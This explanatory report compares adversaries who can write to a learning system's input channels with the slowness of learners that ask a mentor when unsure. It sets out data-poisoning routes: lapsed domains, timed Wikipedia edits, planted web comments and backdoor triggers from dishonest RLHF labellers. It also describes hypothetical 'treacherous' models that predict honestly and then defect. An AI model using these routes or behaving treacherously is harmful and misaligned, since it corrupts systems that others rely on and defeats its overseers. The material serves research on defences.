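# Adversaries who control a learning system's inputs, and how that risk compares with slow learning

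## What the input channels of a learning system are, and the two risks

A learning system gets its behaviour from data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Spam filters, chatbots and programs that read medical scans are all learning systems. Anyone who can supply data to such a system can therefore influence what it does, and adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit this. Other researchers study how a system can learn when a single mistake could do serious harm. A common answer is to have the system ask a trusted person whenever it is unsure, which makes learning safer but slower. It also gives attackers a new target, because the system's questions depend on the cases it receives.

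### How a learner gets its examples

In this report, a "learner" is any system whose behaviour comes from data, whether its developer trains it once or keeps updating it in use. The simplest kind is a classifier, which sorts each input into one of a few categories. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes the usual procedure. A developer collects examples, each consisting of an input and its correct category, called the label. A training program then adjusts the classifier to make a numerical penalty for wrong answers on those examples as small as it can. The trained classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one per category, and the developer hopes that the regions will also be right for new inputs. The examples determine where the boundaries between regions fall, so a person who adds or changes a few examples near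 a boundary may be able to move it.

A learning system can get its examples from a fixed training set prepared before anyone uses it, from a stream of cases that it learns from as they arrive, or by putting questions to someone who knows the answers. According to Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, most language model providers train on static datasets or use paid labellers, and release a new model every few months. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions users accept or reject. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company releases a new version of Composer, its coding agent, as often as every five hours. Each version is tested before release, but its training data comes from whoever is using the product that day.

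### The channels of a present-day system

An input channel is any route by which data reaches a learner, and a large system has many. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of training text. Some of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some from the company's own crawler. The summary also lists licensed works, private datasets from third parties, material written by other AI models, and chats from users who press a feedback button or otherwise agree to share them. The system card that Anthropic published in September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 adds paid workers on outside platforms, who choose between answers and probe the models for unsafe ones.

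Other channels supply input after training. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that developers now connect language models to company databases and documents, which the models use when answering.

| Channel | What comes through it | When it affects behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Pages from public archives and the developer's crawler | In training |
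| Purchased data | Licensed works and private datasets | In training |
| Human labels | Paid workers' choices between answers, and their safety checks | In training, usually late |
| User ratings | Thumbs up or down, suggestions that users accept or reject | In the next round of training, which may be hours away |
| Stored memory | Documents and notes that the system looks up | During use, with no retraining |
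| Live cases | The requests, messages or images to deal with now | At once, and again later if the developer trains on them |

A defender would want finer rows than these, but the public record doesn't contain enough detail to write them. Anthropic's summary describes its private datasets only as covering "diverse domains and content types". AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an outside evaluation of that summary, gives the summary's sections on public and private data transparency scores of about 36 and 35 out of 100. The rows also overlap. A chat that is a live case today may become training text next month, so a person with access to one channel sometimes gets access to a second with no extra effort. Text from other models has no row of its own because it can carry anything that reached those models through their own channels.

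### Four questions about an adversary

An adversary is a party who controls part of an input channel and wants the learner to fail or to serve the adversary's ends. Adversaries differ greatly in power, and to compare them, a defender needs to know which channel each adversary can write to, what share of it they control, whether they can falsify labels or only choose examples, and whether they can react to the learner.

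The channel an adversary can access determines which attacks are possible. An adversary with access to training data can change what the learner learns by inserting or altering examples, which is called data poisoning. An adversary with access only to live cases can only search for an input that the trained learner gets wrong. A backdoor attack normally uses both channels. The adversary plants training examples that contain a signal, called the trigger, and later presents a live case that contains it too. Miller and colleagues give a pair of glasses on a face as one possible trigger. The learner works as before on inputs without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

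*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) calculates the poison rate, the share of training examples that are planted, as p/(n + p), where p is the number of planted examples and n is the number of clean ones. The poison count is p alone, and the same count can give very different rates. A hundred planted examples make a rate of 1% when added to 9,900 clean ones, but only 0.01% in a training set of a million.

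A 1% poison rate can also do more harm than a 1% rate of honest error. Under ordinary noise, as *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) defines it, chance decides which examples are open to corruption, and there is no fixed limit on how many are corrupted. A poisoner can corrupt only a limited number of examples but chooses which ones. The surrounding examples outweigh most of a hundred random errors, but a hundred errors aimed at one spot may determine the system's answer there.

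Some adversaries, such as a dishonest paid worker, can write labels. Others only supply inputs, which someone honest then labels. If every label is correct and only the choice of examples is hostile, this is called a clean-label attack. *SAGE* (2026) points out that these attacks are harder to spot because each poisoned example agrees with its label, so it passes an inspection that would immediately expose a flipped label.

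An attacker who controls only a system's inputs can sometimes cause false labels too. Miller and colleagues describe an early attack on email filters in which a blacklisted sender, knowing that the filter labels everything from their address as spam, sends messages that look innocent. The filter trains on these falsely labelled messages and gets worse.

*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) separates oblivious adversaries from adaptive ones. An oblivious adversary must fix every planted case before the learner starts, which is roughly the position of someone who left a text on a web page two years ago. An adaptive adversary, such as someone who has spent the afternoon typing to the system, watches the learner's decisions and uses them to choose the next case. It also matters whether the adversary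 knows the defences. Miller and colleagues report that quite a few attacks have beaten a defence by targeting it specifically, so a defence has not been tested much if it has only faced attackers who didn't know about it.

### Asking, abstaining and the rules a learner considers

Suppose a filter gives every incoming message a danger score from 0 to 100 and blocks the message if the score reaches some cut-off. The learner has to find the right cut-off. The set of rules it considers possible is its hypothesis class, which here contains all the cut-offs. Each label rules some of them out. If a message that scores 40 is labelled safe, for example, the right cut-off must be above 40. All the remaining cut-offs would let through a message that scores 30, so the learner can act on that message with confidence. Some of them would block a message that scores 70, and others would let it through.

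At that point, a cautious learner asks a person, the mentor, for the right answer on that one case. This request is a query. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives two examples of mentors, a human doctor who supervises AI doctors and a driver who can take over a robotic vehicle. In the paper's model, the learner gets feedback only through queries, whereas the standard theory of learning from a stream supplies it at every step. Cautious querying is the rule of asking, or declining to answer, whenever plausible hypotheses disagree. *Knows What It Knows*, by Li, Littman and Walsh, gave the idea a strict form, in which a learner may answer "I don't know" but must be accurate whenever it makes a prediction.

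Abstention means declining to predict. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel and colleagues (2023) consider medical recommendations, where no advice on a strange case is better than wrong advice. But a learner that isn't penalized for abstaining has little incentive to predict. Jackson and colleagues saw a version of this in Composer, a coding model. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so training pushed it to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Left unchecked, this made the rate of editing fall steeply, so the team changed the reward.

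Goel and colleagues deal with the problem by penalizing some abstentions. In their model, an adversary adds extra cases, called injected inputs, to a random stream of ordinary ones. The learner is penalized for every wrong answer and for every abstention on an ordinary case, but not for abstaining on an injected input. The learner isn't told which cases are injected.

It also matters whether the system learns the right answer after it abstains. Blanchard and colleagues use the example of a processor that either guesses which way a program will branch or waits for the program to get there. Waiting takes time, but it always reveals the answer. When a spam filter sets a message aside, it doesn't learn whether the message was spam unless somebody reads it. A query amounts to an abstention followed by the right answer, but it takes up the mentor's time.

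How much a learner has to find out depends on how rich its hypothesis class is. The usual measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a filter with a single cut-off can either block or allow a message with a score of 50, depending on where the cut-off is set. But if two messages score 30 and 70, no cut-off blocks the 30 and allows the 70. One of the four possible labellings is also impossible for any other pair, so d is 1. A filter that blocks every score between a lower and an upper limit can produce all four labellings of two points. It can't produce every labelling of three, because any band that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, so d is 2. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning when cases arrive at random, but not when an adversary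 picks them, even for a class as simple as cut-offs on a continuous scale.

### The two risks

Slow learning is the drawback of cautious querying: it takes up the mentor's time, delays cases that wait for an answer, and leaves some unanswered. The underlying problem is a shortage of human attention. People cannot judge every training example, as Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and a learner that uses only the examples they do judge will generally learn very slowly. The same shortage limits human approval of risky actions, which may be too many or come too fast to review, and the learner needs something safe to do in the meantime. In *Handling adversarial errors*, Paul Christiano (2016) calculates that if people review a random 1% of decisions, a learner with a wrong idea makes on average 99 bad decisions before the one that brings a correction,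 or about 1,000 bad decisions for ten corrections. A cautious learner avoids these bad decisions by asking first, but this takes more of the mentor's time. Plaut and colleagues therefore require that the rate of queries fall towards zero. Until it does, much depends on asking the right questions. *Active learning for opaque predictors* describes a system that answers a large number of questions each day while people have time to check only a few, and leaves open how to pick the few that matter.

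A hostile party who controls an input channel can decide what the learner learns, what it asks about and when it fails. Christiano was mainly concerned with a learner's own errors, but his argument shows why this risk differs from ordinary ignorance. Many learners have a provable limit on their total number of mistakes. Such a learner may take a very long time to master a rare part of its subject, but its ignorance does little damage because that part seldom comes up. This argument assumes that nobody is choosing the cases. An adversary who can write to the live stream can bring up the neglected part when an error would do the most damage, and one who can write to the training data can create the weak spot in advance. An attack can also do damage without causing an error. NIST counts attacks on availability, which keep other users from getting timely service, alongside attacks that force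 wrong outputs. By that standard, keeping a cautious learner's mentor busy with pointless questions is a successful attack.

### The cut-off example

Both risks are easier to compare in a small example. Suppose the filter has only 1,000 possible cut-offs, and 999 distinct test cases are numbered from 1 to 999 in order of rising danger score. Cut-off k blocks case k and every case above it, so cut-off 1 blocks everything and cut-off 1,000 blocks nothing. Neighbouring cut-offs differ on exactly one case. For instance, cut-off 400 blocks case 400 and cut-off 401 lets it through, so only the label of case 400 can distinguish them.

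Exactly one of the 1,000 cut-offs is right. The mentor can correctly say whether the filter should block any given case. The learner begins with no preference among the cut-offs, sees cases one at a time, and queries the mentor whenever the remaining cut-offs give different answers. After each reply, it discards the cut-offs that the reply contradicts. An adversary, if present, can place cases of their choosing in the stream but cannot change the mentor's replies, so every label is true. The class of cut-offs has a VC dimension of 1, the lowest value that leaves anything to learn, but the number of queries the learner needs still depends heavily on the order in which the cases arrive.

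## Working out what cautious querying costs

If the learner in the cut-off example may choose its queries, it can find the right cut-off quickly. It queries case 500 first. If the filter should block that case, the right cut-off is between 1 and 500, and if not, it is between 501 and 1,000. Each further query halves the remaining cut-offs. Ten answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cut-offs and nine can distinguish only 512, so the learner needs about 10 queries.

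Most learners in use have to take the cases other people send them. Such a learner could predict by majority, giving the answer that most of the remaining cut-offs produce and then finding out whether it was right. After each mistake, it can discard every cut-off that produced the wrong answer, which is at least half of them. The number left falls from 1,000 to at most 500, then 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1, so the learner makes at most 9 mistakes, whatever the order of the cases. It never queries before acting, but someone still has to correct it, and each mistake could be a dangerous message that got through.

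A cautious learner, which asks whenever the remaining possible cut-offs would classify a case differently, makes no mistakes. Suppose the right cut-off is 500, so the filter should let 499 cases through and block the other 500, and the cases arrive in random order. The learner asks about a safe case only if it scores higher than every earlier safe case, because earlier labels already show that any lower-scoring case is safe. It always asks about the first safe case, asks about the second with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on, so the expected number of queries about safe cases is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/499, or about 6.8. It asks about a dangerous case only if it scores lower than every earlier dangerous case, which adds about 6.8 more expected queries, for a total of about 14. If the right cut-off were at one end of the scale, the expected total would be only about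 7.5.

In the worst order, the same learner asks 999 questions. This happens if the safe cases arrive from the mildest upwards and the dangerous ones from the most dangerous downwards, because each answer then eliminates only one cut-off.

### The "knows what it knows" model

The "knows what it knows" (KWIK) model of Li and colleagues forbids wrong predictions, even when an adversary chooses both the right rule and every case. The learner sees the right answer only when it says "I don't know", which it may do only a limited number of times. For a finite hypothesis class H and a mentor who always answers correctly, that limit is |H| − 1, since each query eliminates at least one hypothesis and never the right one.

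Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that no cautious learner can guarantee fewer than these 999 queries for cut-offs. They also give an example in which caution requires far more queries. Suppose exactly one of the 2²⁰ possible 20-digit binary codes is forbidden. A learner that allows every code until it is wrong makes one mistake and then knows the answer, but a learner that may never be wrong has to ask about each new code until it meets the forbidden one, which can take more than a million queries.

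Allowing a single mistake greatly reduces the worst-case number of queries. In the simplest version of the method, the learner goes with the majority if fewer than √|H| of the remaining hypotheses dissent, and asks otherwise. With 1,000 cut-offs, the threshold is about 32. Each query then eliminates at least 32 cut-offs. After a mistake, fewer than 32 remain, and the learner asks whenever they disagree, so the total is at most about 63 queries. Adjusting the threshold along the way reduces this to √(2|H|), or about 45.

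| How the learner works | Order of cases | Most mistakes | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses its own questions | Its own choice | 0 | About 10 |
| Predicts by majority | Any | 9 | None, but someone must correct it |
| Asks whenever cut-offs disagree | Random | 0 | About 14 on average |
| Asks whenever cut-offs disagree | Worst | 0 | 999 |
| Overrules small minorities, one mistake allowed | Worst | 1 | About 45 |
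| Overrules small minorities, two mistakes allowed | Worst | 2 | About 30 |

All of these figures assume a mentor who always gives the same answer to the same case. Inconsistent answers require many more queries. Suppose the learner has to find out how often a mentor would approve a certain kind of request. If the mentor could state the frequency, one query would be enough. If the learner sees only individual yes-or-no answers, the bound in Li and colleagues is (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) queries, where ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure. With both set at 5%, that is about 740 queries for a single kind of request.

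### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner for mentors whose behaviour is partly random. Its task is to act as the mentor would, in a world that never resets after a mistake. Its hypotheses are models of the mentor, and each one assigns a probability to every action the mentor might take. At each step, the learner does the following:

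1. It updates the weight of each model. A model starts with a prior probability and gains weight if it gave a high probability to what the mentor actually did. Only the steps on which the mentor acted count.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designer sets α, and a smaller α keeps more models.
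3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns.
4. It acts according to these lowest probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks the mentor to act instead.

Suppose the learner has kept two models of a driver at a junction. One gives a 70% chance of stopping and 30% of going, and the other gives 50% for each. The learner uses the lower probability for each action, so it stops with probability 50%, goes with probability 30% and asks with the remaining 20%. If the models agreed exactly, it would never ask.

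Cohen and colleagues tried this in a simulated travel agency, where the mentor recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and the mentor makes them at random with probabilities that suit the client. The learner had about half a million models of the mentor. It queried her about 487 times on average over 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Clients needed a recommendation on only about 12,300 of those steps, so the learner asked for help with roughly 4% of the recommendations.

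The theorems give much weaker limits than this. If the right model has prior probability w, it stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The expected sum of the cubes of the query probabilities over all time is at most |A|α⁻³(24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of possible actions. Because this sum is finite, queries become rare, but they need not stop. For example, a query probability of 1/√t at step t satisfies the theorem and produces about 2,000 queries in the first million steps. With the travel agency's numbers, and all the models equally likely at the start, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so a defender can't use it to work out how many mentors to hire. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on the prior a weakness, and suggest starting with a run of consecutive queries to raise the weight of the right model.

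These queries limit the harm the learner can do. If the right model stays among those the learner keeps, any event that would have been very unlikely if the mentor had always acted also has a limited probability under the imitator. This limit shrinks slowly as the event gets rarer. The guarantee holds only if the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, and if one of the learner's models matches the mentor exactly. Cohen and colleagues accept that the second requirement is often unrealistic. They also give no general advice on choosing α, which should be well below w, and the designer usually doesn't know w.

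### The 2021 exchange about the number of queries

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Michael Cohen (2021) presented the imitator to AI safety researchers as protection against adversaries within its own hypothesis class. If that class contains every program of a certain kind, some of those programs may pursue goals of their own. Such a program could predict the mentor correctly for a long time, gain weight, and then make one false prediction when that suits its goal. Cohen argued that querying the mentor whenever plausible models disagree would limit what these "treacherous" models could achieve. In the comments on the post, Paul Christiano asked how many queries this would take.

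Christiano described a case with N hypotheses, of which one is right, and N decisions. On one decision, which the learner can't identify in advance, all the bad hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action and only the right one differs. On each of the others, a single bad hypothesis differs and the rest are correct. The learner sees one hypothesis differ every time and can't tell whether it is the right one, so it has to ask about all N decisions. If the hypotheses start out equally likely, the right one has a prior probability of 1/N, and the number of queries grows as the inverse of that probability. Researchers usually hope for logarithmic growth, which for a prior probability of one in a billion would mean about 30 queries instead of a billion. Cohen agreed that his method could do no better in this case, and said the bound he had proved was worse.

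Vanessa Kosoy answered with a rule that lets the learner act despite some disagreement among its hypotheses. She assumed two possible actions and hypotheses that make definite predictions. She also assumed that the right hypothesis has a prior probability of at least δ, that all the malign hypotheses together have at most ε, that a predictor with no malign hypotheses is safe, and that asking never makes a safe situation unsafe. The learner first discards every hypothesis with a prior below δ. For each decision, it adds up the prior probability of the surviving hypotheses that favor each action. If one action leads by more than ε, the malign hypotheses cannot have changed the outcome, so the learner takes that action. It also acts if all the surviving hypotheses agree, and otherwise it asks.

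While plenty of probability remains, the learner asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half of what remains. After roughly log(1/ε) queries, about ε is left. Each surviving hypothesis has probability at least δ, so at most about ε/δ of them remain, and each later query eliminates at least one. The total is therefore on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ. For 1,000 equally likely cut-offs, of which at most 10 are malign, this is roughly 7 + 10 = 17 queries. In Christiano's case, nearly all the hypotheses are bad, so ε is close to 1 and the total is again about N.

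Christiano accepted that this settled the question for mentors who behave predictably, and expected something like (ε/δ)² queries for mentors who don't. He doubted that ε/δ would be small. If a program that imitates the mentor honestly takes 100 more bits to describe than a treacherous one, a prior that favours short programs makes the ratio about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, which would require more queries than any mentor could answer.

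Cohen replied that bad models have no incentive to spread out their errors. A single query eliminates every model that makes a false prediction at that moment, so the models can force many queries only by failing at different times. Doing so would help them as a group by exhausting the mentor, but no individual model gains by choosing a worse moment. Since some moments are much better for an attack, Cohen expected many of the errors to coincide. Christiano objected that a competent model would avoid any moment at which the learner was almost certain to ask. If there are a billion such models and the mentor can answer only a billion questions, he argued, the learner should expect to lose about as much as the billionth-best opportunity for an attack is worth. Cohen answered that the learner asks because its models disagree, so a false prediction triggers its own query as long as the learner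 has kept an honest model.

Cohen's answer is convincing for a learner that can ask every time, but it doesn't show that the learner will make few queries. That depends on his prediction about how the models would behave, which he conceded might be hard to formalize except as an assumption. Nobody in the discussion had a way to measure ε or δ for a real system.

### Why the rate of asking can fall to zero

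Plaut and colleagues use distances between cases instead of prior probabilities. They assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a class that the learner knows. Either this class has a finite VC dimension and no adversary can concentrate the inputs on a few points, or it has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition under which an adversary may choose every input exactly. They prove that without some such restriction, a learner that asks ever more rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. They also assume "local generalization", which means that an action the mentor chose in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case. The loss of safety is at most a constant L times the distance between the two cases.

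The learner combines two rules. Under the first, it keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the class, follows policies in proportion to their weights, and occasionally queries the mentor at random times and uses the answers to correct the weights. Under the second, before acting, it looks for the nearest earlier query in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take, and asks the mentor if that query is too far away. The first rule keeps mistakes rare, and the second limits the added risk from each one, because the learner only acts on its own close to a case where the mentor did the same thing. Multiplying these two limits shows that the learner's total extra chance of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, goes to zero as the planned number of steps T increases.

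The learner queries less often over time because each query about an unfamiliar case makes nearby cases familiar. A learner that will run for longer has to use a smaller radius to decide which cases count as familiar, so it needs more queries to cover the space, but their number grows more slowly than the number of steps, T. If each case is a point in n dimensions, the number of queries grows roughly as T to the power (4n+1)/(4n+2). With a million steps and constants of 1, the learner queries on 10% of steps in one dimension and 72% in ten.

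This model compares the learner and the mentor on the same inputs, so it doesn't penalize the learner for ending up in a worse situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to settings in which an action can permanently change what happens next. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. A learner that experiments to find out which is which risks permanently low reward, but a mentor can show it which action to take.

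The proof builds the new learner from an ordinary algorithm that receives the right answer at every step. It first changes the algorithm to receive answers only on random queries, then adds the distance check, which makes the total extra risk shrink as T grows. It then shows that any learner whose extra risk shrinks this way also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, because the shortfall is at most about T times the extra risk. Both the shortfall and the number of queries grow roughly as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), so both fall to zero as a share of T.

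The query rate falls very slowly when cases have many features. With constants of 1 again, a learner in ten dimensions must query on about 53% of a million steps, and the rate reaches 10% only after 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, and no such detector exists. They expect that examples collected in advance could greatly reduce queries, since this learner starts with no knowledge. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) returns to prior probabilities and proves a similar pair of guarantees for a learner that hands control to a mentor when it is uncertain. The paper leaves a computable version to future work.

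### Random review instead of questions

Random review is cheaper, and Christiano's figure of 99 unnoticed bad decisions assumes a 1% sample. If people check a share p of decisions, each bad one has a probability p of bringing a correction, so a correction takes 1/p bad decisions on average, of which (1 − p)/p pass unnoticed. The number varies widely. With a 1% sample, a correction comes within 69 bad decisions half the time, but one time in ten it takes more than 229. A learner that needs 9 corrections, like the majority learner in the cut-off example, makes about 900 bad decisions on average, 891 of them unnoticed. Checking 10% of decisions reduces the 891 to 81, at ten times the cost in staff.

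These figures assume that a reviewer who looks at a bad decision can recognize it. Christiano gives an example where the error is much harder to find. A learner must say whether the number of primes from 1 to 8,000 is odd or even. The reviewers split the range in half, ask about each half and check that the answers are consistent. They then choose one half at random and repeat the process until they reach a single number, which they check by hand. If the learner's only error is to believe that 1 is prime, its answer is wrong every time, but each review has one chance in 8,000 of reaching the number 1, so the learner will give about 8,000 wrong answers before anyone corrects the mistake. A cautious learner that was unsure about 1 could have asked about it directly.

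### When waiting does harm

All the proofs that favour asking assume that the learner can wait safely for an answer. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano questioned this assumption too, and suggested that many well-behaved systems might all stop at once. Something similar happened on a small scale in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic signals across the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm before they proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), the company said at a later hearing that the surge had also delayed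 answers on its hotline for emergency crews.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that these vehicles generally stop and ask for remote help when unsure, and that the fault seemed to lie in how the company managed its operations, not in the cars' software. Even when the average rate of queries is low, a company can be unprepared for a surge. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask one question every ten hours, and each question takes a minute to answer. Two people can handle those 100 questions an hour. If all the cars ask at once, the same two people need more than eight hours to clear the queue.

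Removing the mentor doesn't solve this problem. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) notes that mentors can be too expensive at scale, and studies a learner that abstains rather than asking for help. It learns only from cases familiar enough that an error can't be catastrophic. This suits tasks in which doing nothing is safe, but not driving, where a car that stops at a junction obstructs traffic.

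Cohen has proposed placing mentors in driving simulators that show them everything they need to know about the car's surroundings. A few seconds before the car may need help, the system alerts a mentor, who starts driving in the simulator without yet controlling the car. The mentor is therefore already responding to the traffic when the car hands over, and Cohen thinks that a person with five seconds' preparation would crash little more often than an ordinary driver. One small team could supervise many cars. The scheme depends on the car detecting its uncertainty a few seconds early, which is harder when the danger appears suddenly. The team can be small only if the cars need help at different times, so an operator would have to employ enough mentors for an event like the power cut or accept that some cars will wait.

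## Finding out who can write to each channel, and at what cost

An adversary can increase the drawbacks of caution by choosing the learner's cases, or do damage earlier through its training data. To judge how likely either attack is, a defender has to find out who can write to each input channel, what resources they would need, and how much of what they write would reach the learner.

### Lapsed web addresses and Wikipedia

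More people can write to the web than to any other channel. For years, data poisoning researchers assumed that an adversary could get bad examples into a training set, and studied the effects. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants to train on one downloads the pictures from those addresses. The owner of an address can therefore swap a picture after the dataset's compilers have seen it. If a web domain lapses, anyone can buy it. Carlini and colleagues found that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. The buyer can't change the captions, so this adversary controls the inputs but not the labels.

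New datasets have the same weakness. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that anyone could have bought for less than $1,000. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought several lapsed domains and answered every request with an error message. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an adversary could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs of a past attack and found only one domain whose owner and images had both changed. The new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. Six of the datasets now come with digital fingerprints of their images, which let a downloader detect a swap.

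Anyone can edit Wikipedia too, but other editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. This protects readers better than learning systems, because developers train on periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia. A copy keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied, even if an editor corrects the article soon afterwards. Articles were copied in a regular order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when most of them would be copied to within about half an hour. From 18 months of edit records, they estimated that an adversary could have got false text into 6.5% of the English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%, and the highest figure was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expected that bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

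### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published corpus for training language models, while Common Crawl supplies 97%. Most pages in Common Crawl belong to people who would never knowingly help an adversary, but some of those pages let visitors post comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a planted comment would end up in a training corpus.

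They began with 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of late 2025 and found a comment system on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers, which averaged about 38 words. They then extracted the plain text with the software used for Dolma 3, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Finally, they applied Dolma 3's filters, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed. The table shows what this would mean for 10,000 pages picked at random.

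| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment system | 3.4% | 340 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 244 |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 70 |
| The page passes the check for English | 40.4% | 28 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 13 |

Multiplying the three main figures gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The filters remove most pages that have comments, whether or not the comments were planted. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than the poisoned ones. Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds to get more of them through, but the survival rate did not rise significantly.

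The 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the corpus, because it applies to a collection more than a thousand times larger than Wikipedia. If an attacker can reach only 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles, as Carlini and colleagues estimated, that is about 0.004% of the corpus, roughly a thirtieth of what an attacker could reach through comments.

The 0.13% is a ceiling, since an adversary would have to post on every page that has a comment system to reach it. A less ambitious adversary might want only 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, which can be enough to plant a backdoor. At the estimated rates, they would have to try about 186,000 randomly chosen pages and post a comment on each of the roughly 6,300 that have a comment system. Automated posting could easily handle that many.

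The estimate also assumes that the adversary can post wherever there is a comment system. In a separate sample of 372,883 pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, or 23%, accepted comments from people without an account. If an adversary used only such pages, and comments there survived at the same rate, the ceiling would fall to about 0.03%. That is less than half of Wikipedia's share, so comments can reach more of the corpus than all of Wikipedia only if the adversary is willing to create accounts in bulk. The lower ceiling would still be about seven times what the Wikipedia attack could reach.

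Moderation could reduce the figure further. The real comments that the researchers replaced had already got past any spam filter or moderator, and an adversary's comments might not. For ethical reasons, the researchers tested posting only on their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, with its default settings, and not on real sites. The estimate also relies on the filters of one open corpus, and the big AI companies may use stricter or looser ones. The 0.13% is a share of documents, and a planted comment is usually a small part of its page, so the poisoned share of the text is much lower.

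Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had passed all the filters. Claims that one brand or product was better than another survived in 65.3% of the rewritten documents, while strings of random characters survived in only 1.2% and a backdoor's trigger phrase in 6.7%. Rewriting therefore hinders an adversary who needs exact text to survive much more than one who wants to spread an opinion.

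### Why advertisements failed as a route

Text in advertisements seems unlikely to reach Common Crawl's archive, because an advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty. Buying advertisements would otherwise look like an easier way to put text on thousands of pages, because an advertising network places them automatically and the page's owner doesn't approve each one.

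The researchers then revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run the code. Most of the slots now filled, but 76% of them held a frame from another site, which browsers prevent the host page from reading. Another 5.6% contained readable text, none of it written by an advertiser. Two-thirds of this text was Google's automatic topic suggestions, and the rest was stray code. Browsers isolate advertisements for reasons unrelated to AI, but the isolation also keeps them out of training text. The study left out sponsored articles and advertisements that publishers place themselves. These appear as ordinary text, but an adversary would have to arrange them with one publisher at a time.

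### Paid workers and dataset sellers

Fewer people can write to purchased data and paid labels, and they do so under contract. A developer that buys a dataset has to trust the seller and all of the seller's suppliers. Little is publicly known about those suppliers, but researchers have simulated dishonest paid workers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback passes workers' judgements to a language model in two stages. First, workers compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and a separate program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Then the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulates a worker who adds a secret word to harmful requests and then chooses the more harmful answer. The worker wants a model that refuses harmful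 requests as usual but obeys anyone who includes the word.

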